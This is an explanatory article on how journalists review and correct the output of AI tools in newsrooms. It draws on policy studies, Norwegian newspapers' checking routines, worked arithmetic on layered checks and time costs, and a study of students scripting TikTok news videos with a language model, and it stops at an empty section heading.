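# Human Oversight of AI in Newsrooms: How Journalists Check Automated Tools and What Shapes the Check

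## What a human in the loop means in a newsroom, and why editors insist on one

Human oversight of AI in newsrooms means that journalists review, correct and approve the work of automated tools. News organisations use these tools to transcribe interviews, translate articles, summarise documents, suggest headlines and, in some places, draft whole stories. Most of the newer tools run on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which compose text by predicting likely next words. Almost every news organisation with written rules for such tools promises that a person will check the output.

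Editors usually call this a "human in the loop", which strictly means that a person must review or approve each AI output before anyone uses or publishes it. "Human on the loop" describes a looser arrangement in which the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. If that person goes to lunch, a system with a human on the loop keeps publishing articles, while one with a human in the loop publishes nothing until she returns.

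### Where a person can step in

Suppose a reporter at a regional newspaper covers a council vote to close a swimming pool. She records the meeting and runs the recording through a transcription tool. Then she gives the transcript and the council's budget papers to a language model and asks for a 400-word draft. She corrects the draft, an editor approves it, and it goes online under her byline, which tells readers who is responsible for the story. Two days later a councillor complains that he never said the words the article attributes to him.

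People had five chances to prevent or repair this, beginning with the choice of tool. Somebody at the newspaper, probably a manager, picked the transcription service and the model, probably for the whole company. *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026), a research briefing from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), reports that newsroom policies rarely, if ever, give practical guidance on working with outside suppliers' tools. It also cites a study of 16 AI tools' terms of service, most of which let the supplier change the terms without notice. The terms a manager vetted may therefore change while the newsroom is still using the tool.

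The instruction, or prompt, comes next. If the reporter supplies only council documents, the draft will omit the swimming club, and nothing in it will show the omission. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) treats this as a basic limit of ordinary checking, which examines what the AI returns and cannot reveal relevant sources that the AI never retrieved. The paper recommends that organisations review their recurring prompts and search settings, and look at what these leave out.

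By oversight, most people mean checking the draft. Journalists who correct or rewrite machine-produced text before publication are doing what translators call post-editing. Here the reporter would compare each quotation with the recording and each figure with the budget. She is well placed to do this because she was in the room, but she may not do it. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is in charge of responsible AI at Czech Television, told Ramaa Sharma, "It is very easy not to open the citation snippets." She was one of 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics Sharma interviewed for the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*.

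The editor who approves the story sees less than the reporter does. He reads a finished article, usually without the recording, and can ask whether it is fair and legally safe, and whether a number looks odd. But an invented quotation from a councillor looks much like a real one. The editor does have the power to refuse to publish the story.

After publication, a newspaper can only correct its errors. It can amend the article and tell readers it has done so, but by then people have read and shared the wrong version. A newsroom that keeps its humans on the loop relies on corrections for any errors the monitoring misses.

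### From templates to language models

Journalism has used automation for more than 50 years, according to CNTI. The best-known early case of automated writing began in 2014, when the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, started using software from Automated Insights to write its short reports on companies' quarterly earnings. AP's journalists had been writing about 300 of these reports a quarter, and the software raised the number to more than 3,000.

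People wrote a template, which is a set of sentences with gaps, plus rules for choosing between them. If a company's earnings per share were above analysts' forecasts, the software picked the sentence for that case and filled in the figures from a data feed. At first, editors read every story and reported faults. Within months, once engineers had fixed those faults, most stories were published without anyone reading them first.

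An editor does not need to check every story a template produces because templates make predictable kinds of errors. A template will not invent a chief executive, but it will fail when the data are wrong or when a rule misses a case. For example, if a company splits each of its shares into seven, the price of one share drops accordingly, and software with no rule for splits will report a collapse. The same error will recur in every story that meets that condition, but one repair to the template removes it from all of them. So it made sense for people to focus on the template and the data and watch the individual stories from a distance, which moved them from in the loop to on the loop.

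A language model composes each text anew, so an editor has no template to inspect, and the same instruction can produce different wording on different days. The model can also hallucinate, which means presenting as fact something its sources don't support, such as an invented quotation. One good summary is therefore weak evidence about the next, and anyone who wants to know whether an article is right has to check it against its sources. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most of the newsroom AI rules that Becker, Simon and Crum (2025) could date in *Policies in Parallel?* appeared the following year, and the researchers think the release probably prompted them.

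### Four reasons for the check, and how well they hold

Editors insist on a human in the loop partly because AI makes mistakes. Of the 52 policies Becker and colleagues studied, 36 mention pitfalls of AI, most often hallucinations, biased models and copyright trouble. Emily Goligoski points out in Columbia Journalism Review's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) that a newsroom risks its reputation if it publishes AI-generated mistakes.

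But a high error rate justifies a human check only if the human finds the errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own knowledge or a check would show it to be wrong, makes that less likely. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), a review of research on AI and journalism, gives some reasons why newsrooms may be especially prone to it. People tend to assume that a computer is more objective than a person. A language model can also imitate a newspaper's house style, which journalists normally take as a sign that an editor has already been through the text, so they check it less carefully. Deadlines also encourage journalists to accept the output, as does the effort of correcting it, since substantially revising a machine's draft often takes more thought than writing from scratch. Experimenters have begun to measure how often journalists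 miss errors as a result.

Accuracy could stop being a reason to keep a human in the loop. AP's editors stopped reading each earnings story when they judged the mistakes rare enough. An editor who wanted human review only for accuracy would likewise have to stop reading each story from a language model once it made fewer mistakes than the staff.

Editorial responsibility means that a named person or organisation answers for what it publishes. A court can order a publisher to pay damages, a press council can censure an editor, and a reader can complain to the person in the byline. None of these remedies works on a language model, so someone would still have to answer for the text even if the model never made a mistake.

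Responsibility, though, requires only some real power over the result, not a human in the loop. The editor-in-chief of a large newspaper answers for thousands of articles she has never read, and AP answered for its unread earnings reports. Where the person checking lacks that power, the check can become a way of assigning blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a system's failure without having had real control over it. Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the system and those who built it.

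A newsroom manager might buy an AI tool and set a quota, with an editor getting two minutes to check each article. If an invented quotation is then published, the editor is on record as having approved it. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* describes this as a risk for front-line staff and proposes extending accountability to the people who require the use of AI, configure the systems and set the conditions of review. Sorrentino and colleagues add that a journalist may defend a bad choice by citing the tool's reasonable-sounding explanation, while the company cites its rule that a human is in the loop.

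Editors also say that readers expect a check. The best evidence on readers comes from yearly surveys by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at the University of Oxford. The latest, *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), covered nine countries. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* that, on average, 12% of respondents said they were comfortable with news produced entirely by AI, and 19% with news produced by AI with some human oversight. The figure for news made by humans was 67%, according to a summary in fg-zettelkasten (2026), an online research notebook.

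So oversight helps, by seven percentage points, and leaves four people in five unpersuaded. The previous year's survey had a finer scale. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (2025), which covered six countries and about 12,000 people, comfort stood at 12% for news made entirely by AI, 21% for news made mostly by AI with some human oversight, 43% for news made mostly by a journalist with some help from AI, and 62% for news made entirely by a journalist. The biggest step on that scale comes at the point where the human stops supervising and starts writing. (The fall from 21% to 19% between the two years means little, since the set of countries changed.)

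In the 2025 survey, the researchers also asked how comfortable people were with particular tasks being done "mostly by artificial intelligence with some human oversight". Comfort ranged from 55% for correcting spelling and grammar to 33% for writing the text of an article and 19% for creating an artificial presenter or author. The oversight was the same for every task, so here too readers seem to care more about what the AI is doing than about whether someone is watching it.

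Only 33% of respondents thought journalists always or often check AI outputs before publishing them. The figure was 25% in Britain and 44% in Argentina. These answers are poor evidence of what newsrooms do, because few respondents have been inside one and the answers closely follow people's general view of the press. Among those who strongly trust the news, 57% thought journalists checked regularly, against 19% of those who strongly distrust it. Still, the answers are evidence against the idea that a promise of human review will reassure the people who most need reassuring.

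Public attitudes to AI are mixed. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 72% of people who use AI to get news trust the answers, based on the 2026 survey, which Simon co-authored. But these people chose to use the tool, and only 9% of people do so across the six countries with earlier data. Readers may want something else from a newspaper. On this evidence, their wishes are a good argument for human authorship but a rather weak one for human review.

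The remaining reason is that journalists regard judgement as part of what makes their work a profession. Fabrice Fries, chairman of the French news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP), told the Chinese news agency Xinhua on 7 November 2026, "In the end, it's the journalist that decides, that verifies, and that publishes" (Chen, 2026, *Human judgment must guide AI use in journalism, says AFP chairman*). Fries uses AI every day and thinks it is useful for preparing interviews, organising information and editing video. He does not think it can ask questions on the ground, build trust with sources or decide whether a story is newsworthy. He said AFP's policy lets AI assist its journalism but not generate content.

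Fries gave the example of fact-checkers at AFP, who may use software to examine a suspected deepfake, a fabricated video or recording that passes for real. Even if the software proves that the video is fake, he said, a journalist must still judge and decide. The example assumes that the software is right, so fear of error cannot be his whole reason. He is claiming that the decision belongs to journalists, even if the software is more accurate.

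Journalists who make this argument have jobs at stake, and self-protection may be part of their motive. *On Controlled Change* (2025) reports that interviewees in Dutch newsrooms said one of the most important things in their guidelines was to make sure that AI complements the human elements of journalism and does not replace them. That motive does not make their claim false. A tool can be right or wrong about the budget figure, but not in the same way about whether the closure of a swimming pool belongs on the front page. Somebody has to make that choice on behalf of readers and be able to defend it. But the professional argument does not support a check that comes only at the end, because by the time an editor approves a finished draft, somebody or something has already picked the angle and the quotations. A newsroom that takes Fries's view seriously therefore has to keep people in charge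 from the start.

### Editorial authority and its three parts

Editors use these reasons to defend different things. Sorrentino and colleagues offer a way to separate them by defining editorial authority as a combination of decision rights, epistemic warrant and responsibility. Decision rights are about who chooses what gets published. Epistemic warrant is about who has the standing to say what is true, or, in their terms, whose claims to knowledge others recognise as legitimate. Responsibility is about who must answer for the outcome.

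In a newsroom without AI, knowing what happened, deciding to publish it and answering for it usually go together. A reporter at a council meeting knows what the councillor said because she heard him, she and her editor decide to print it, and they answer for it. If she skips the meeting and works from a machine-written summary, the editor still decides and she is still responsible for the story under her byline. But she can no longer vouch for what happened, because she and the editor know only what the summary contains, not what the councillor said.

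Sorrentino and colleagues worry about this drift, which they call an internal migration of authority from journalists to language models. They stress that no newsroom decides on it. Habit, fluent prose, deadlines and the tool's place in the workflow gradually turn the journalist from a writer into someone who validates the tool's output. They also describe an external migration, from newsrooms to the technology companies that supply the tools, which small newsrooms are least able to resist. If they are right, the moral crumple zone results when the other two parts of authority move away while responsibility stays behind.

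How far the migration has gone is less certain. Their paper is a narrative review of 209 texts, so it offers an interpretation of the literature, not a measurement of newsrooms, and they say other reviewers might organise the material differently. The three-part definition is useful either way, because it lets one check whether any human in the loop can refuse to publish, has the means to know if the text is true, and has her name on it.

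### What newsroom policies promise

Three peer-reviewed papers have examined news organisations' written policies on AI. CNTI counts 97 distinct policies across the three. Their samples overlap, so their findings are not fully independent.

Becker and colleagues did the most detailed work. They contacted 207 media organisations in twelve countries, mostly in Western Europe and North America, and heard nothing from 127 of them. They ended up with 52 policies, many of which they found online or got from contacts. Of these, 44 require human supervision in some form, but only 34 require it at all times for the text or other product, and 38 don't require supervision of the algorithm itself. Only four mention any mechanism for enforcing the rules, so the researchers call most of the documents "essentially toothless".

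Mathias-Felipe de-Lima-Santos, Justin Yeung and Tomás Dodds analysed 37 AI guidelines from 17 countries. Almost all of them strongly require that humans always supervise the technology, according to a summary in *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026), a study of Norwegian newsrooms. Dodds told the Reuters Institute, in *AI newsroom guidelines look very similar, says researcher who studied them*, that most also place editorial values above the use of the technology. *Media Self-Regulation in the Use of AI*, by Sánchez-García, Diez-Gracia and colleagues, likewise found an emphasis on human oversight and on verifying content. The consultancy Atrevia reports in *Beating to Windward* that, in what appears to be the same study, 98% of the documents stress human control but only 76% stress fact-checking. If these figures are right, a fair number of newsrooms promise human supervision without emphasising fact-checking,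 which would be the supervisor's main task. A smaller comparison, *Local Differences, Global Lessons* (2025), found that every news organisation in its sample requires human oversight before anyone uses or publishes generated content.

According to a CNTI report, few of these documents include clear oversight mechanisms, and some refer to "proper" or "appropriate" uses without defining either word. An editor who consulted such a policy about the swimming-pool story would learn that he must check it, but probably not whether that means listening to the recording.

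Becker and colleagues use institutional isomorphism, a sociological term for the tendency of organisations in one field to grow alike, to explain why so many newsrooms promise a human in the loop in such similar terms. Faced with a technology they do not understand well, organisations copy others that seem successful, follow the norms of their profession and respond to outside pressure. Newsrooms' social media rules never converged to the same degree. If copying explains much of the agreement on a human in the loop, that agreement is weak evidence that the arrangement works. The latest dated policy in the sample is from July 2023, and some newsrooms will have rewritten theirs since.

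In a late-2024 survey cited by CNTI, about 80% of 221 journalists in the Global South said their newsroom had no AI policy, though the researchers expect that this has changed. Having a policy doesn't ensure oversight either. Claudia Báez, who works with Latin American newsrooms and belongs to the group behind the briefing, says formal frameworks rarely enter the daily workflow, while journalists use personal AI accounts without oversight. The human in the loop then exists "as a concept rather than as a practical safety measure". She finds more promise in La Silla Rota, a Mexican news organisation that has built its staff a simple chatbot to answer questions about when they may use AI.

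## Norwegian newspapers: an AI check, then the reporter, then the editor

In some Norwegian newsrooms, keeping a human in the loop is a daily routine. In *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, the researcher Christoph Trattner (2026) describes what he learned when he asked three news organisations about the burden of this work. They were Schibsted Media, which owns the national newspaper VG; Bergens Tidende (BT), a regional daily also owned by Schibsted; and Fjell-Ljom, a small local paper in the mountain town of Røros.

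None of them had measured how long the check takes, so the times he reports are estimates. Trattner says he is not neutral. He directs a research centre for media technology at the University of Bergen that Schibsted and BT help to fund, and he is preparing a grant application with Fjell-Ljom. The people he asked described their own employers' systems. His article is therefore good evidence of how these newsrooms organise the check, but weaker evidence of how well it works.

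### Four steps at VG

VG, Norway's largest newspaper, publishes roughly 200 new articles a day. For each one, a language model suggests a headline, search terms and other details. A second model checks these suggestions before any journalist sees them. Then a journalist checks them. In some newsrooms that use the system, an editor checks them too.

An automated check takes little effort, so it makes sense to run it first and filter out the worst attempts before a journalist sees them. The people responsible for the story check last, when they can still change or reject what the models produced. They also have the most reason to care about the headline, because a wrong one can libel someone, whereas a poor search term only loses the paper a few readers.

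Schibsted's own accounts describe the people in more detail than the checking model. Juan Carlos Lopez Calvet, the group's director of data and AI, told a conference in Singapore that "we always add humans in the loop" and make them accountable for anything the group does with AI (Lok, 2025, *How Schibsted is using AI to boost efficiency for their newsrooms*). He also said Schibsted has a company-wide performance indicator for the use of AI tools. However, nobody could give Trattner a measured figure for the time staff spend checking AI.

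VG's journalists were already checking AI output before the paper adopted its current system. In 2024 Jari Bakken, a newsroom engineer at VG, told a conference of WAN-IFRA, the international association of news publishers, that a journalist always reviewed and rated the paper's AI-written article summaries. VG then compared the final text with the AI's version, which would at least show how much people were changing.

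VG has since built more than 30 internal AI tools. One of the most popular, the Buddy Reader, suggests improvements to a journalist's draft, and VG (2026) reports that a person reviews every suggestion before using it. Journalists choose when to query the tool, and do so around 400 times a week. The headline system automatically produces suggestions for 200 articles a day, or about 1,400 a week, and people who review that much material can tire of it.

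### Why one in six is not an error-detection rate

In October 2026 the checking model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. Calculating the checker's error-detection rate, the share of faulty attempts it rejects, requires knowing how many attempts were faulty, so the rejection rate alone doesn't show that the checker catches a lot of errors.

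Suppose, in an invented example, that the first model makes 600 attempts and the checker rejects 100 of them, or one in six. That rejection rate is possible whether the checker catches most errors or few. If 100 attempts are faulty and the checker rejects 80 of those along with 20 good ones, it catches 80% of the errors, and 20 of the 500 suggestions that reach journalists are faulty. If 300 attempts are faulty and the checker rejects 90 of those along with 10 good ones, it catches 30% of the errors, and 210 of the 500 suggestions are faulty.

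To tell these cases apart, Schibsted could ask journalists to judge a random sample of accepted and rejected attempts without telling them which were which. The October figure also counts attempts, not articles, so one difficult article can add several attempts to the count if the system tries again after a rejection.

The rejection rate is still worth watching. If it jumped from one in six to one in two the week after a supplier updated its model, somebody should find out why.

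### How much protection several checks add

An error seems very unlikely to get past a checking model, a journalist and an editor. Suppose the first model produces 100 errors and each check would catch 80% of them on its own. If each check is equally likely to catch any error, regardless of what the others caught, the first leaves 20 errors, the second leaves 4 and the third leaves about 1 (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%).

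That multiplication is valid only if the checks miss different errors. If all three miss the same 20, the second and third checks catch nothing new, and all 20 errors are published.

Real checks probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 80 of the 100 errors are obvious, such as a misspelt name, and each check catches 95% of them. The other 20 are subtle, such as a headline that slightly overstates what a court decided, and each check catches only 20% of them. Each check alone still catches 80 errors (76 obvious and 4 subtle). But two checks together leave about 13 errors, and three leave about 10, nearly all of them subtle. A newsroom that knew only the 80% figure would expect 4 errors after two checks and about 1 after three.

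The value of each check therefore depends on whether the checker has information the others lack. Two language models may well miss the same errors, since they are trained on much the same kinds of text. The reporter has information that neither model has, because she did the interviews and knows what the court decided. She is less likely to notice a mistake that was already in her article, since she believes it and a faithful headline will repeat it. An editor has a better chance of catching that mistake if he asks whether the claim is plausible. If he only compares the headline with the article, he repeats the model's check and takes longer to do it.

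### The cost of a check at Bergens Tidende

In 2019 BT began using software to collect property sales from public databases and write basic local stories about them, according to *I am a local journalist*, an article on the trade site Journalism.co.uk. The paper is stricter about generative AI. Its reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day, and it does not currently let AI write them. Once a story is finished, AI may write a summary, which the reporter is responsible for checking. An editor checks it afterwards.

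Jan Stian Vold, BT's development editor, gave Trattner his estimates:

- a reporter who knows the story needs from a few seconds to a couple of minutes to check the summary;
- the editor's look adds a minute or two;
- a reporter would need three to five minutes to write the summary by hand;
- about one AI summary in ten needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or because it misses what the reporter considers the main point.

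From these one can work out when the AI saves time. The expected time for an AI summary is

reporter's check + editor's check + (chance of a fix × time to fix)

and the newsroom breaks even when this equals the time for a summary written by hand. Take one minute for the reporter's check, one and a half for the editor's and four for writing by hand, all roughly the middle of Vold's ranges. The chance of a fix is his one in ten. The time to fix a summary is an assumption, two minutes. An AI summary then takes 1 + 1.5 + (0.1 × 2) = 2.7 minutes.

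How much time this saves depends on whether an editor would also have looked at a summary the reporter wrote herself. If not, using AI adds the editor's time. If so, the editor's time is the same either way and doesn't affect the saving. The table shows both cases, first for the reporter and then for a colleague who has not read the story and is assumed to need three more minutes to read it.

| Who checks the AI summary | Does an editor also read hand-written summaries? | AI summary, minutes | Reporter writes by hand, minutes | Time saved by AI, minutes |
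|---|---|---|---|---|
| The story's reporter | No | 2.7 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| The story's reporter | Yes | 2.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| A colleague new to the story | No | 5.7 | 4.0 | −1.7 |
| A colleague new to the story | Yes | 5.7 | 5.5 | −0.2 |

The AI saves the reporter a little time in both rows. At 20 stories a day, the whole newsroom saves between 26 and 56 minutes. The saving in the first row disappears if both checks take two minutes and BT's reporter writes quickly, because an AI summary then takes 4.2 minutes, compared with 3 by hand. When an editor reads every summary anyway, the AI saves time across the whole of Vold's range.

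Better models hardly change the total time. Halving the share of summaries that need a fix, from one in ten to one in twenty, saves six seconds per summary. Even if half of them needed fixing, the total would be 3.5 minutes per summary, still under four. Reporters spend nearly all of that time checking, and they have to check the good summaries too. A better model could save much more time only if reporters checked less carefully or not at all.

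The colleague saves no time because he must first read the story to find out what a correct summary would contain. (He would also have to read it to write the summary by hand, so the AI would still help him if that were his job. But the paper has a reporter who can write it in four minutes.) Trattner thinks this explains why office workers complain about AI's mistakes more than BT does. In an office, the person who has to check an AI-generated document often did not do the work behind it. Trattner cites a survey by the software company Workday of 3,200 employees who use AI at large companies, in which rework took up nearly 40% of the time that AI saved. In another survey, of 1,150 American employees, researchers at BetterUp and Stanford found that each piece of AI-generated work that looked finished but wasn't took nearly two hours to deal with.

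Trattner acknowledges that these surveys rely on self-reports and cover longer documents, so they are not a fair comparison with a news summary. His explanation is still plausible, and the reading time in the table probably shows its smallest effect. A colleague who had to check a full AI draft against a two-hour recording would need far more than three minutes. A story's author can check the AI version fastest, provided she wanted one in the first place, and some reporters do not.

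A quick check may also be a poor one. Reading a 60-word summary once takes 15 seconds at 240 words a minute, so a check that takes "a few seconds" is too short to read all of it. Vold's figure of one in ten, like VG's one in six, counts only the faults that people found. A reporter who only glanced at every summary would find few faults and spend little time checking, and both results would look excellent. As far as BT knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way. That is reassuring, but BT would know only if somebody had noticed one.

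### How hallucinations can be both rare and common

Vold told Trattner that there are "almost never hallucinations" in the summaries. Johanna Johansson, from Schibsted's AI Foundations unit, told him that "hallucinations are surprisingly common". BT belongs to Schibsted, so this looks like a contradiction inside one company.

Vold was talking about summaries of stories that a reporter had just finished, while Johansson was talking about AI-generated content in general. A model that shortens a finished article is given all the relevant facts, so it has little need to add any. A model that answers an open question or drafts from scattered notes has to supply facts missing from its input. Trattner adds that a checker who knows the material may also spot the remaining errors faster, and says he cannot separate this effect from the model making fewer errors.

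A person's position in the company could also matter. If one AI output in 200 contained a hallucination, everywhere and for every task, a reporter who finishes one story each working day would see about one a year and would reasonably call that almost never. A central team responsible for 1,000 outputs a day would see five a day.

### Fjell-Ljom: a small paper builds its own check

Fjell-Ljom has reported more trouble with hallucinations than BT. It has used AI in its daily work on a trial basis since January 2026, on more than a hundred stories. The tasks include summarising documents, reworking press releases, drafting stories, suggesting angles and headlines, and answering legal questions about access to public records. In *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* ("The newsroom must own the workflow, not just the test", 2026), editor-in-chief Liv Maren Mæhre Vold and development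 editor Iver Waldahl Lillegjære write that the models invented quotations, mixed up dates and sums, lost important context and stated conclusions more firmly than the sources supported.

Fjell-Ljom's editors asked the model to summarise the minutes of a meeting. Several times the summary included quotations, although the minutes contained none. Their content was not exactly wrong, but nobody had said those words. Summarising is therefore not safe in itself. BT's tool also summarises, but it shortens a finished news story that the reporter knows well, while Fjell-Ljom's had to turn bare minutes into something like news.

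The editors reduced the problem by adding a step in which the model checks the quotations in its own answer. The model will sometimes repeat its own mistakes, but finding a given sentence in a document is a different and easier task than writing a readable summary, so a model that gets the summary wrong can still get the check right. An even simpler check would work for these minutes. They contain no quotations, so any quotation in the summary is an error, and a few lines of ordinary code could find it. The editors say they prefer fixed rules and checks to generative AI wherever a task allows it. Fixed rules also tend to fail in different ways from a language model, which makes them more useful alongside it in a series of checks.

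People decide when a task requires journalistic judgement or an assessment of sources, or when a mistake would have serious consequences. AI never makes editorial decisions. The editors found that errors arose when the task was unclear, the model lacked context, or nobody had decided at what point a person must check. They first asked which model was best, but became more interested in how to arrange the work around it.

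Fjell-Ljom also has unusual control over its tool. It runs models from the French company Mistral on its own machine, so its sources and internal documents are not sent to outside services. The model changes only when the newsroom replaces it. The editors admit that local models are not always as strong as those run by outside services, and that they have not yet built tests they can rerun whenever a model, prompt or workflow changes. Without such tests, Mæhre Vold and her colleague can say that the extra step reduced the invented quotations, but not by how much.

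Fjell-Ljom did this without a newspaper group or a large development department behind it, but it had help. It developed a tool called deskiQ with the technology company Optimalisert, and the county of Trøndelag has granted it up to 276,125 kroner for a training project (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026, *Fjell-Ljom får 276.000 kroner til KI-prosjekt*). The paper hopes eventually to sell AI courses and advice to other small organisations, so it has a commercial interest in being known for doing this well, though its readiness to list its own failures counts in its favour.

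Other Norwegian newsrooms are less careful. Håvard Wannebo, one of two AI mentors from the national association of local newspapers and a contributor to Fjell-Ljom's project, has seen serious misuse on his visits. Silvola's *KI-mentorene har rundet 60 redaksjoner* (2026) reports that the mentors have visited 60 newsrooms and often have to urge restraint. In the autumn of 2026, the Norwegian press council censured the news site Nettavisen for printing a quotation that an AI tool had invented. *Norsk tidning fälls för AI-genererat citat* (2026), in the Swedish trade magazine Journalisten, reports that Nettavisen had attributed the quotation to Anja Bakken Riise, a former leader of an environmental organisation.

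## Do journalists catch AI errors? A newsroom study and experiments

The people checking AI output at Nettavisen missed an invented quotation, and reviewers at other newsrooms have also missed errors that were then published. But these cases don't show how often reviewers miss errors. To calculate that, a researcher has to know where all the errors are, and a newsroom usually knows only about the ones it found. Researchers have tried to get round this by following a newsroom closely and recording every fault, or by planting errors and counting how many people notice.

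### A student newsroom on TikTok

In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025) followed a newsroom of five journalism students for 14 weeks. The students turned articles from their university's news outlet into short videos for TikTok, and one of the researchers acted as their editor.

News videos on TikTok often present a story as a sketch. In one, characters called School District and Teachers Union, both played by the same student, argued about a teacher shortage. The students wrote such scripts with ReelFramer, a tool that some of the researchers had built. A student pasted in an article, and the language model GPT-4 picked out its people, places and activities. The student chose a style, such as a re-enactment or a comic analogy. The model then proposed characters, a plot and key facts, followed by a script. At each step before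 filming, the student could accept the suggestion, edit it or ask for another.

The students made 26 videos and the editor published 16, which drew more than 500,000 views. She reviewed the first version of every video. She called a problem major if the whole video had to be refilmed and minor if only part of it did. She traced 11 of the 15 major problems and 15 of the 19 minor ones to the AI.

The students had learned the lines in these scripts and performed them. One script used "a little bird told me", which is a strange way for a journalist to attribute information. Another contained the phrase "a comedy of wonders". When the editor asked why they had kept such lines, they usually answered, "I guess it seemed OK."

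The most common major problem was a tone so positive that the video resembled an ad. Other major problems were excessive length and too few facts. The most common minor problems were awkward phrases and confusing names for characters. The editor's list has no category for false statements, although a few scripts were missing a fact or left one unclear. The study is therefore mainly evidence about tone, clarity and news sense, and it doesn't measure how often a journalist would miss a wrong date.

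The students did catch the AI's worst suggestions. For a story about doulas, who support women through pregnancy, the tool proposed that the students play pregnant Black women. They felt they could not do this respectfully and changed the characters to worried relatives. One student threw out a jokey script about domestic violence and wrote her own. The team also decided not to make a sketch from a story in which Black women talked about Black History Month. Suggestions that would embarrass the performer are harder to overlook than a script that is slightly too cheerful.

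### Did the AI cause more mistakes?

The students used ReelFramer for 20 of the 26 videos (77%), so it is no surprise that the AI accounts for a similar share of the problems, 26 of 34 (76%).

The same comparison works per video. There were 26 AI problems in 20 videos made with the tool, or 1.3 each. If all eight human problems had been in the six videos made without it, that would also be 1.3 each. In fact some of the human problems were in videos made with the tool, so those videos probably had somewhat more problems in total. That still wouldn't show that the AI was to blame. Every student used ReelFramer for a first video, when all of them were beginners, and some skipped it later for stories they had reported themselves and knew well. (The paper's video-by-video figures add up to 39 problems, not 34, but the AI's share is 77% there too.)

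Working without the tool was not clearly safer. One student used it once, decided he understood the format and wrote his next three scripts himself. The editor liked his creative touches but found that all three had too little information to publish. But the creator of the project's most watched video by far, the one about domestic violence, also wrote it without the AI. To find out whether ReelFramer caused more mistakes, the researchers would have needed a control group of similar students who wrote scripts for the same articles without it.

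The study shows that students accepted the AI's mistakes even when they had to say them aloud. The students reported changing "about half" of each script, but nobody counted the errors they removed, so the share they accepted is unknown.

The figures are also uncertain because they depend on one editor's judgment. She decided what counted as a problem and, after talking to the student, where it came from. When a script drafted by the AI and edited by a student contained incorrect information, she attributed the error to the AI. No second person judged the problems independently, and the figures leave out any she missed.

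Wang and colleagues think the students deferred to the AI because they were new to this kind of video and treated the tool as the expert. That is plausible, but some students may also have taken less care because they knew an editor would look at everything they filmed. A reporter might do the same if she knows two more people will read her summary.

The researchers suggest that a checking screen should mark which text the AI wrote, so that an editor knows where to concentrate. This would have helped the student newsroom's editor with most of the problems she found. The marks would also have to stay in place after the writer edits the text, since a sentence written partly by the student and partly by the model might be one that nobody feels responsible for.

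### Professionals missed the same kinds of error

The researchers repeated the exercise over four weeks in 2024 with two television journalists from local American stations. Each made three videos, all with the tool. The editor traced four of their six major problems and five of their eight minor ones to the AI.

One journalist filmed the line "How about I come and start training my own railings?" The editor wondered whether "training railings" was a local expression, but it wasn't. "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing," the journalist explained. The journalist had learned from years of experience to question what people say, but assumed that an unfamiliar phrase from the AI must mean something.

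Both professionals improved quickly once the editor had pointed out what to look for. The students' progress was slower and less even:

| Creator | Video 1 | Video 2 | Video 3 | Video 4 | Video 5 | Video 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | all | part | part | part | none | none |
| Student 2 | all | part | all | all | all | part |
| Student 3 | all | part | part | all | – | – |
| Student 4 | all | part | all | part | part | none |
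| Student 5 | all | all | all | part | – | – |
| Professional 1 | all | part | none | – | – | – |
| Professional 2 | part | all | none | – | – | – |

*How much of the first version each creator had to film again, according to Wang and colleagues.*

Only three of the students' 26 videos needed no refilming, and Student 2 was still refilming whole videos at the fifth attempt. The editor said students learned when they connected the tool's tendencies with the standards of their profession. By the end, they could partly predict its suggestions. This is encouraging for training, but two professionals are too few to show that experience speeds up learning. The creators also practised on a single tool that behaved consistently. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4, and a newsroom that switches models may have to learn a new set of faults.

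### Heavy editing is not the same as checking

Both groups said they rewrote about half of each script, but both missed errors. An editor who sees a heavily marked-up draft might conclude that someone has checked it thoroughly, even though the writer may have spent the time on jokes and rhythm.

Journalists' own accounts of their editing are also incomplete. For *What Comes After the Algorithm?*, Thäsler-Kordonouri (2024) interviewed journalists about how they post-edit automated news stories, then compared automated stories with their edited versions in a sample of 282. The edited stories differed significantly from the originals, and some of the steps the journalists had described showed up consistently. But their accounts did not fully match the edits in the larger sample, which also included kinds of changes that nobody had mentioned in the interviews.

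People who have edited for years do much of it by habit and would struggle to list every step, so interviews and estimates about checking, including those from BT, should be treated with care. A checking screen should save the AI's version next to the published one, as VG did with its summaries, so that the newsroom can see what people change. The comparison would show only the changes, so finding the errors that remain would take a separate check against the sources.

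Automated articles can still be hard to read after journalists edit them. *Too many numbers and worse word choice* studied how readers responded to automated articles that journalists had sub-edited before publication. Readers found them harder to understand than articles written entirely by journalists. They disliked, for example, the number of figures and how the articles used percentages and rounding. The study recommends that journalists use fewer numbers and explain difficult words better. A reporter who checked each figure in such an article against the data could approve all of it and still leave in too many numbers.

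Results were better for video. In a study led by Neil Thurman at LMU Munich, audiences liked automated news videos as much as human-made ones only if people had edited them, according to the university's *Automated news video production is better with a human touch* (2024). But liking a video is a different measure from understanding an article, and audiences can't judge the accuracy of either without seeing the sources.

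### Puzzles with planted errors

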